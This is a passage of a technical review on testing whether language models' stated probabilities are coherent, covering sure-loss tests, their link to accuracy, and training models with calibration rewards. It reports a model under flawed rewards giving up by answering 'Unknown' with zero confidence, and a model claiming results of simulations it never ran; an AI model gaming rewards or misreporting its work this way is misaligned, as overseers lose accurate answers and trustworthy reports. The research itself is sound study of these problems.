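Pal and colleagues could identify wrong bets because they had told the models which preferences to act on. Yamin and colleagues instead look for patterns that no preferences could explain. They give a model a description of a patient and ask how likely a disease is. In a separate session, they give it the same description and ask for a decision, such as diagnosing the disease, ruling it out or abstaining. They know which patients have the disease but don't tell the model.

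One test looks at patients who got the same stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 24 of those 30, but in only 7 of the other 70. Its decisions must therefore reflect information about who is sick that its stated probability doesn't include. If the model applies the same preferences to every patient, those preferences can't explain the difference. A strong dislike of missing a disease would lead it to diagnose more of the 100 patients, but wouldn't help it tell which ones are sick.

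Yamin and colleagues measure how far a model's stated probabilities fail to account for its decisions by trying to predict the decisions from those probabilities, with and without the true diagnoses. If the stated probabilities are the ones behind the decisions, adding the diagnoses shouldn't improve the predictions.

Their other main test checks whether decisions change in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Let p be the probability of disease, and let u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) be the value the model places on decision a when the patient does and doesn't have the disease. The expected advantage of decision a over decision b is

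p[u(a, 1) − u(b, 1)] + (1 − p)[u(a, 0) − u(b, 0)]

This is a straight line in p, whatever the values are, so it can't rise and then fall. Suppose a model diagnoses the disease in 20% of patients when its stated probability is low, 60% when it is in the middle and 30% when it is high. If these differences are too large to be chance, no set of values fits. When there are more than two options, the test also assumes that adding a third doesn't change how often the model picks one of the first two relative to the other.

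Both tests allow for some randomness in the model's decisions and for attitudes to risk that make it treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are. A further test checks whether the same probabilities can explain the model's choices in several tasks with different options. Yamin and colleagues apply the approach to several families of models in four medical settings.

The tests can show that a stated probability is not the one behind a decision, but passing them doesn't show that a model would bet at the odds it states. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that gave random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first test. A model that always reported the square of its credence, stating 0.25 when its credence was 0.5, would also pass the first test. It would pass the second as well, because squaring keeps the credences in the same order.

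Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability and the decision in separate sessions to keep the stated probability from influencing the decision, as is known to happen in experiments with people. But if each conversation is its own agent, a mismatch may only show that one agent stated the probability and another made the decision.

### What a stake means to a model

A person in a betting experiment can lose money they want to keep. Pal and colleagues tell the model in their prompt that no real money is involved, and Goldstein tells it in a casino prompt to assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. In both cases the stake is only a description of what kind of agent the model should calculate for, and the model loses nothing if its answer is wrong.

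Such a bet can test whether a model uses the same probability when it works out a bet as when it is asked for a probability directly. This is useful to know about a model that will make decisions as well as forecasts. But the bet can't give the model a reason to reveal what it thinks, as a bet does for a person. A model could also pass the test by following the instructions carefully, even if the probability it used both times wasn't its credence.

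Larger imaginary sums don't solve the problem. A model may treat a million imaginary dollars differently from ten because people in its training data do, and we couldn't distinguish this from caring about the money. Goldstein makes a related point with a thought experiment about an agent trapped inside a language model that can act only by setting the model's token probabilities. The agent might have coherent credences and goals but not care about winnings in the casino, in which case its losing bets would tell us little about its beliefs.

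A reward during training is different because it changes the model itself. Rewarding a model for accurate probabilities can make it more likely to produce them, whether or not it wants the reward.

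## Sure-loss tests of language models

An imaginary stake gives a model no reason to be honest, but a coherence test doesn't need one. The tester asks for the probabilities of related events, treats the answers as prices and works out what an opponent could win. Early tests on chat models were simpler and checked a few equations. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined each model's answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

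P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

No model was coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs averaged near zero. Sums with one extra plus sign came out too high, and sums with two extra plus signs were about twice as far off.

A judge who pulls every answer towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose the judge imagines an event eight times, adds one made-up success and one made-up failure, and reports the share of successes. If the judge's underlying credence is θ, the average report is 0.8θ + 0.1. In the sum above, the two plus terms add an extra 0.2 and the minus term removes 0.1, so the total is 0.1 too high. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models behave like this judge, though a rival explanation based on random noise fits their data about as well.

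The same judge passes the most familiar check, since its average reports for A and not-A are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1. A tester who relies on one or two equations can therefore miss a bias that affects every answer.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar's linear program finds the best set of bets against all of a model's answers at once, so they didn't have to choose between equations. They needed events with known logical relations, so they used stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. The prompt listed the stock's returns over the previous 60 days, measured in standard deviations, but didn't name the company.

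The next day's return had to fall in one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These bins can be combined into 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event and the certain one. The model was asked about each of the 14 in a separate session, as if by different users, and gave each probability to four decimal places.

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released before the first of these dates, so it couldn't have memorised the returns. An opponent could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against it. The arbitrage profit equals the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set, so on average the worst of the 14 probabilities was off by about a fifth of a percentage point. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

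The earlier stock example was an unusually bad case, since its profit of about 0.011 is more than five times the average for GPT-OSS-120B.

The other 14 models included recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All of them did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, and the worst, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its probabilities would have had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Andrews and Sarkar also calculated each model's Brier score once the returns were known:

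| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average | Pairs of models it separates, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 |

A measure separates two models if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero. The two measures ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.91).

Andrews and Sarkar conclude that coherence varies more than accuracy. The ranges in the table exaggerate the contrast, because arbitrage profit is in units of probability while the Brier score is in squared units. A probability that is off by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Most of each Brier score is also an unavoidable penalty that all the models share, because nobody can predict the next day's return well. The counts of separated pairs are a fairer comparison. They show that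 arbitrage profit is much more precise than the Brier score on a sample of this size, as we should expect, since luck in the stock market can't affect the profit.

Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If a model has a gap of 0.2 on one event, some coherent set of probabilities would have a total Brier penalty at least 0.04 lower whatever happened, or about 0.003 lower for each of the 14 events. The Brier scores span only 0.019, so this guaranteed loss is a noticeable part of the range. The rest of the correlation could come from smaller gaps on other events, or from weaker models being worse at both tasks. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on the 2025 returns, which could have improved their Brier scores.

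### Events that have to fit together

Adding questions about two stocks at once made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. The prompt gave the history of both stocks, and the new questions asked about combinations, such as stock A in its lowest bin and stock B in its highest. Adding these 16 combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the total profit in the original test. Questions that linked several days also raised the profit.

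Adding events to a set can never lower its arbitrage profit, so this rise might reflect the larger number of questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight events, four of which were the bins for one stock. In a linked set, the other four events divided one of those bins according to what the second stock did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that bin. In a dispersed set, each of the other four events came from a different bin, so no such equation applied. The profit was higher for linked sets, by 0.0010 with two stocks and by 0.0021 with two days. The model's answers were more likely to conflict when their probabilities had to satisfy an exact equation.

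### Coherence as a guide to accuracy

If coherent models are usually more accurate, a coherence test could help judge forecasts that nobody can check yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied this with 242 forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o turned these into groups of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or questions about one event, a second event given the first, and both together. Models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, then answered each question separately.

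One measure of incoherence combines a Dutch book with a scoring rule. A hypothetical trader can move the forecaster's probability for an event from f to p, earning ln p − ln f if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. These earnings equal the reduction in the logarithmic penalty from replacing f with p. The measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee over a group of questions. If that profit is positive, the trader's probabilities are certain to have a lower total penalty than the forecaster's.

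For probabilities a and b given to an event and its negation, it is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and so do probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01. The arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar use is therefore 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure is much higher for the second pair, at about 0.057 compared with about 0.010 for the first, because an error near 0 or 1 counts for more under the logarithmic rule.

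Paleka and colleagues counted anything of 0.01 or more as a violation. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of the negation pairs from the forecasting websites and gave conflicting answers to 56% of the pairs that merely paraphrased a question. More incoherent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the check:

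| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule for conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

General ability explains part of this. The same forecasters' error rates on a set of college exam questions correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten checks. The product rule check correlated more strongly with Brier scores than either the exam error rates or the full set of checks, but with so few forecasters, the differences between individual checks are uncertain.

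Making a forecaster more coherent tests more directly whether coherence brings accuracy. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, found the coherent probabilities that the best trader would have chosen, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. Repeating this made the model's answers more coherent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably make them more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

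This is consistent with the theorem that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. The theorem is about the total penalty for the whole group of questions, and the program kept only one answer from each group. For the forecaster that gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to not-A, correcting these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total Brier penalty whether or not A occurs. But if A occurs, the penalty for A alone rises from 0.16 to about 0.30, so the corrected forecast looks worse to anyone who checks only that answer.

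Coherence can also help to tell which of a single model's answers to distrust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a preprint, compares two routes to the same probability. In one type of question, the model sees reports about a claim and each source's record of past reports. It gives the probability that the claim is true. In separate sessions it also says how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful or careless. Suppose it gives 0.6 for a careful source, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the claim should then have probability

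0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

If the model directly gives a claim a probability of 0.80 but its conditional probabilities imply 0.74, an opponent can combine conditional bets to buy a bet on the claim at 0.74 and sell the same bet to the model at 0.80.

Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which in this example is 0.34. Across seven current models, the average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12) and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37). For the best two, the routes differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The gaps were close to zero on simple artificial items that stated every number, because these required only calculation, although DeepSeek V4-Pro still contradicted itself on some of them. The gaps were larger on claims with several parts, reaching 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 when the prompt also replaced the numbers with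 words such as "usually". Models that wrote more reasoning were not more coherent.

The items had known correct answers, so Potash could compare the gaps with actual errors. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some correlation is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be wrong. A large gap is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. In Gemini 3.8 Flash it was mostly the direct answer, while in Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro it was mostly the answer built from the parts.

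### Remarks, headlines and separate sessions

The same model can look coherent or incoherent depending on the prompt. In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 events and changed the prompt. Telling the model how often each bin had occurred in the last 60 days lowered the profit. Telling it to count the occurrences itself and start from those proportions raised it a good deal. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it much more.

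Irrelevant remarks had some of the largest effects. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention of drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. The worst were a remark that the requester's gut feeling was "around 70%" and one that expressed optimism about the stock.

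If a stray "70%" pulls every answer towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement will add up to more than 1. Optimism about a stock might be real evidence that it will rise, but a coherent forecaster would then lower the probability of a fall to match.

The conflicts between GPT-OSS-120B's answers were stable as long as the prompt stayed the same, so random variation isn't their main cause. The model gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, and averaging the runs lowered the profit only modestly.

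The sure losses almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions in one session, and those that remained were about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, but pairing events with a looser logical relation made the answers less coherent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and films. They tested whether models followed three rules, using ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of exhaustive, incompatible outcomes add up to 1, a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and two descriptions of one event get the same probability. Under the second rule, for example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% with critics than above 90%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered in separate chats, more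 than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, 3 of 30 scenarios did for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma. The samples are small, and the counts don't show how large the violations were.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that carries over from one chat to the next. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because a model that can see its earlier answers may choose later ones to fit them. Coherence within a conversation would then show only that the model can do the arithmetic, as in Goldstein's example.

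Passing a sure-loss test also doesn't show that a model responds correctly to evidence. In the same study, each model was told about eight fictional types of protein, how their hidden properties were distributed, and how those properties affected test results. The model had to work out how likely each type was, given the results so far. After several tests, five models answering without written reasoning gave the correct type at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a program that chose its own tests and calculated the probabilities exactly. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version, where the probabilities could only be approximated by simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. It came close to the correct probabilities only when it could execute code.

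### Wording or belief?

A person who gives different probabilities for "it will rain" when the question is phrased in two ways has probably been careless. Conflicts in a model's answers could likewise come from the phrasing rather than from a conflict in what the model represents about the world. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) looked for the source of such conflicts in Jev, a commercial "typed-decision" model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, for example, the task was to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, Jev was asked whether that label applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did. A tenth question asked which of the three was right.

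They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and obtained its probabilities both from its token probabilities and by asking for them in words. The table compares the answers for a label and for its negation, which should add up to 1:

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
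| Average total minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |

Jev's advantage over the token probabilities was just as large on pairs where both systems gave the label a similar probability, so greater confidence doesn't fully explain it. But Qwen's two columns come from the same model and err in opposite directions. Its token probabilities favoured "no" to both the label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its stated probabilities leaned towards "yes" to both. Such a large reversal must come at least partly from how the probabilities were extracted.

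Jev was not coherent either. The average distance of its totals from 1 was about five times what its slight variation between identical requests would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Sending all ten questions in one request made no difference, although it did for GPT-OSS-120B. Jev may be unable to compare its answers before giving them, but its design isn't public.

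Jev's errors partly resemble those of the judge who pulls every answer towards 0.5. Its average for a single label was 0.38, where coherence requires 1/3. A judge that reports 0.72θ + 0.14 would produce that average, and would also average 0.62 for "one of the other two labels", as Jev did. But Jev averaged 0.67 for "not this label", which describes the same event. No rule that depends only on the event's probability can explain this difference, so the wording must matter. Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, nearly the amount by which its answers for a label and its negation failed to sum to 1. Li and colleagues accept that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording.

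One way to separate noise from a lasting conflict is to ask each question in several wordings. Potash did this for some items, using the openings "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". A gap that changes sign from one wording to the next is noise, while one that stays the same suggests a lasting conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. The part that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.40, and 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that included zero. Averaging over rewordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol also had a persistent part clearly above zero, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol.

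These three openings are very similar, so a gap that persists across all three might still depend on phrasing more broadly. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a reason to expect such dependence in any model that imitates text well. Imagine a body of text by two authors, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. The first author wrote 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the informal ones. A perfect imitator would give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. Its probabilities for the claim and its negation add up to 1 in both styles, so a test that uses only one style would find no inconsistency. But an opponent who buys a bet on the claim at 0.3 in the informal style and sells it at 0.7 in the formal style gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

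A model that imitates text is right to treat style as evidence about who wrote a passage, but a user's informal typing isn't evidence about whether a claim is true. A test can therefore find a real inconsistency in the answers people get from a model without finding two conflicting beliefs inside it. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that answers within one question format were close to coherent, while bets across formats or on negations could guarantee the model a loss of up to 0.15 per unit staked. This is a single-author preprint on small models, but the argument about style doesn't depend on their size.

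### Which number is wrong?

A sure loss shows that at least one of a model's stated probabilities has to change, but researchers can easily read more into it. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, to fail. They added the two percentages, subtracted 100, and averaged the results over 60 scenarios. The averages ran from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and 14 of the 16 were positive. They call a positive result optimism.

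But a positive total doesn't show whether the model overrates success or failure. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% gets +15, and so does one that gives success 45% and failure 70%. A general tendency to agree with whatever the question asks about would produce positive results too, as it may have done in Jev's answers about single labels. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average for each kind of question with 50%, but the scenarios don't guarantee that half the plans should succeed.

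The control questions are more informative. When the scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the discrepancy disappeared. So the models could handle complements, and the conflict arose when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

### What the choice of events can hide

The result of a sure-loss test also depends on which questions the tester includes. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of three labels, exactly one of which applies. Any two of these numbers are compatible, because two mutually exclusive labels can have a total probability of 1. But all three add up to 1.5, so a tester who checks only pairs would miss the inconsistency. Dragonevskiy points out that checking every logical relation among an arbitrary collection of claims is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. Testers can therefore check only part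 of any large and varied collection.

The tester also has to be right about how the questions are related. The relationship is clear for four bins of stock returns, but not always for questions about elections or films, where a small difference in the rules for settling two questions can make seemingly contradictory answers both reasonable. Paleka and colleagues had a language model check every group of questions for such mismatches, but any it missed would count as the forecaster's error.

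Some bad forecasters pass sure-loss tests easily. A model that gives 50% to everything satisfies the checks for negations and paraphrases, as Paleka and colleagues note, though it fails the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. On the 14 stock events, its four bins would add up to 2, and its arbitrage profit would be 0.25, a little worse than Mistral Small's. But a model that gave each bin 0.25 and added correctly would have a profit of zero without using the stock's history.

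A dogmatic forecaster passes every test of this kind. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters combined near-zero incoherence with near-total confidence on most items, and concluded that some of the apparent coherence was a sign of overconfidence. Testers should therefore report how extreme a model's probabilities are alongside its arbitrage profit.

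### What outcomes add

A proper score shows the dogmatist's inaccuracy as soon as events are settled. It can also correctly rank an incoherent forecaster above a coherent one. Suppose A has a chance of 0.5. One forecaster gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, while another gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to not-A. Only the first allows an arbitrage profit, which is 0.1. But the first has a total Brier penalty of 0.52, while the second has an expected penalty of 0.68, because the first forecaster's probabilities are closer to the true chances.

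Scores can also miss faults, because they cover only the questions that the tester asks. If the tester asks the first forecaster only about A, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises its penalty by just 0.01 on average. With a true chance of 0.5, the penalty on a single question either rises by 0.11 or falls by 0.09, depending on the outcome, so it takes about 400 settled questions before the average increase is twice its standard error. One extra question, about not-A, reveals the fault. Similarly, when Jev chooses among three labels in a single question, its probabilities always add up to 1, so a score based on that question alone wouldn't reveal that it gives each label too much probability when asked about them one at a time.

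The sure-loss test has its clearest advantage when outcomes are far away. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming the stock would still be trading, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the profit on next-day returns. The larger profits mean that the long-range answers are less consistent with one another, but not necessarily less accurate. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 groups of related questions about events up to 2028. Forecasters can be tested for coherence on these questions now, and the outcomes will later show how well coherence predicted accuracy.

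## Training models on scores and on sure-loss penalties

Developers use scores to train models. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its output would have scored better. As a result, the model more often reports probabilities in ways that score well.

### What predicting text rewards

Pretraining, the first stage of training, already uses a strictly proper score. The model reads existing text, gives a probability to each possible next token, and receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its expected penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token follows that text. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) conclude in *Know When You're Wrong* that pretraining promotes calibration.

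The probabilities that minimize a text predictor's penalty are frequencies of what people write. If seven in ten writers complete a sentence with a popular myth, the best predictor gives the myth 0.7, even though it is false. The imitator that Dragonevskiy described, which gave one claim 0.7 in formal prose and 0.3 in informal prose, has the lowest penalty possible for a predictor of its text. The penalty doesn't include a comparison of the two numbers, so more text or a larger model wouldn't make them agree.

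The same loss can score beliefs about truth if the next token is a verdict on a claim. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on data that included the question "Is this answer correct?" with "Yes" or "No" as the next token. The model's average calibration error across seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

Two common methods that train on rewards or preferences made the same model's confidence less reliable. If answer A has a 60% chance of being right, a model rewarded only for correctness scores highest on average by always writing A, whereas a model trained on the logarithmic penalty minimizes its average penalty by writing A with a probability of 0.6. Xie and colleagues call the result of reward training overconfidence, but we would also expect a model to write A with a probability of 1 if it had simply learned to choose its best answer.

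### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as a separate number and make the reward depend on it. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q that the answer is correct. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and the algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

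One might worry that a model could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, since such a report is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence is q = p, which earns p². The model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct, because p² rises with p and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

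Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
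|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness had a Brier penalty of 0.37 on HotpotQA. This equals its error rate, and is the penalty it would get by claiming certainty every time. The combined reward lowered the penalty to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from no longer claiming false certainty, and less came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

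The combined reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of only 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. On HotpotQA, a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers had an error of 0.07, nearly as good as the combined-reward model with the analysis. On mathematics, such judges were better than the combined-reward model at separating right answers from wrong ones, unless the researchers first showed that model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty.

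### Rewards that favour a wrong answer

The argument above depends on the relative size of the two terms. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which other rewards have both properties. Let a model with confidence q earn f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one. If both functions are smooth, the reward for honesty is proper when some non-negative weight w satisfies

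f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q)

This is the random-price form of a proper score, with rewards in place of penalties. An honest model with probability p of being correct then expects

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

Differentiating V cancels the terms containing w and leaves f(p) − g(p). This difference never falls as p rises, because f never falls and g never rises. So if a correct answer scores at least as high as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0, the difference is never negative and V never falls. The scoring then gives a model no incentive to choose an answer that is less likely to be correct.

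For the reward that Damani and colleagues used, f(q) − g(q) is 2q, which only just meets the condition at q = 0. If we double the Brier penalty, the difference becomes negative at low confidence, and a model with less than a 50% chance of being correct gets a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With a logarithmic penalty of the usual size, that threshold is about 65%. A smaller logarithmic penalty can work if the model is not allowed to state confidences too close to 0.

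We can see the sound rewards as a series of bets. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the scores from such quizzes over many thresholds always gives a reward that favours both honesty and effort. If we give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), a model with stated confidence q receives a total of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

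The bad rewards do cause trouble in practice. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B under different rewards and measured its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
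| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the bad rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. As the theory predicts, its accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, where it gains the most by giving up.

The theory describes which behaviour a reward favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the model solved only 32% of the hard problems and could have earned more by giving up on many of them. On another set, the same change reduced accuracy to almost zero. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either, since one reward that met them cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in the second set.

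A reward can also give a model too little incentive to guess when it is unlikely to be correct. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about world events, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. When they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct, reported with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.01. Chandak and colleagues added another point for each correct answer, which raises that expected reward to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

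### Does a good score bring coherence?

These rewards are calculated from one answer at a time, without comparing answers for consistency. Damani and colleagues still found an improvement in consistency, which they measured by asking the same question repeatedly. On HotpotQA, the model's average confidences in its different answers to a question added up to about 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals were above 1 but closer to it than after training on correctness alone.

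Chandak and colleagues ran a broader test, using the checks that Paleka and colleagues developed for related forecasting questions. Their final model had trained on about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the guaranteed profit of a trader under the logarithmic measure, so lower is better:

| Check | Before training | After training |
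|---|---|---|
| Two events and their conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| An event and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks together | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The detailed results in the paper's appendix show an overall reduction of about 15%, which conflicts with the 44% given in the main text. The comparison also covers only one trained model, and results on the simplest check got worse.

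In theory, a model that perfectly minimised a proper score would be coherent if the way a question is put carried no information about its answer, because its numbers would then be the actual chances of each event given what it knew. Without that condition, the model can be incoherent. Suppose people who write forecasting questions tend to ask about things that don't happen, so that "no" is correct 60% of the time. A model that knows nothing else about a topic then minimises its expected Brier penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.4 on every question. Asked separately about A and not-A, it gives 0.4 to both. The total is 0.8, which allows a Dutch book, although the model is calibrated and no other constant answer would have scored better on the training questions.

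Training on each question together with its negation would remove this problem, because "yes" would then be correct exactly half the time. Chandak and colleagues don't explain why results on negation got worse, but a reward that scores questions separately does little to directly encourage improvement.

Real models also don't fully minimize their training loss, and the Brier score does little to remove the small incoherence that remains. If a model gives 0.52 to both A and not-A, changing both to 0.5 would lower its total penalty by only 0.0008. If it gives 0.51 to each, the same change would lower the penalty by 0.0002. The arbitrage profit is 0.02 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so halving the incoherence halves the profit but cuts the Brier gain to a quarter.

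### Penalising the best Dutch book

Andrews proposes penalising incoherence more directly, by the arbitrage profit available on each batch of a model's answers. This penalty can be calculated without knowing any outcomes, so a developer can invent as many test problems as they like, including problems about the distant future or imaginary places. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting conflicts between the model's answers as violations. A second model could also search for new problems on which the first is likely to fail.

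The opponent's bets show how the model's probabilities should change. If the opponent has only one best set of bets, and its stake on an event is b, raising the model's probability for that event by a small amount changes the opponent's profit by −b times that amount. Against probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A, the opponent sells half a unit of each bet, so both stakes are −0.5. Lowering either probability by 0.01 reduces the profit by 0.005. The penalty therefore pushes both probabilities down equally, whichever event is more likely.

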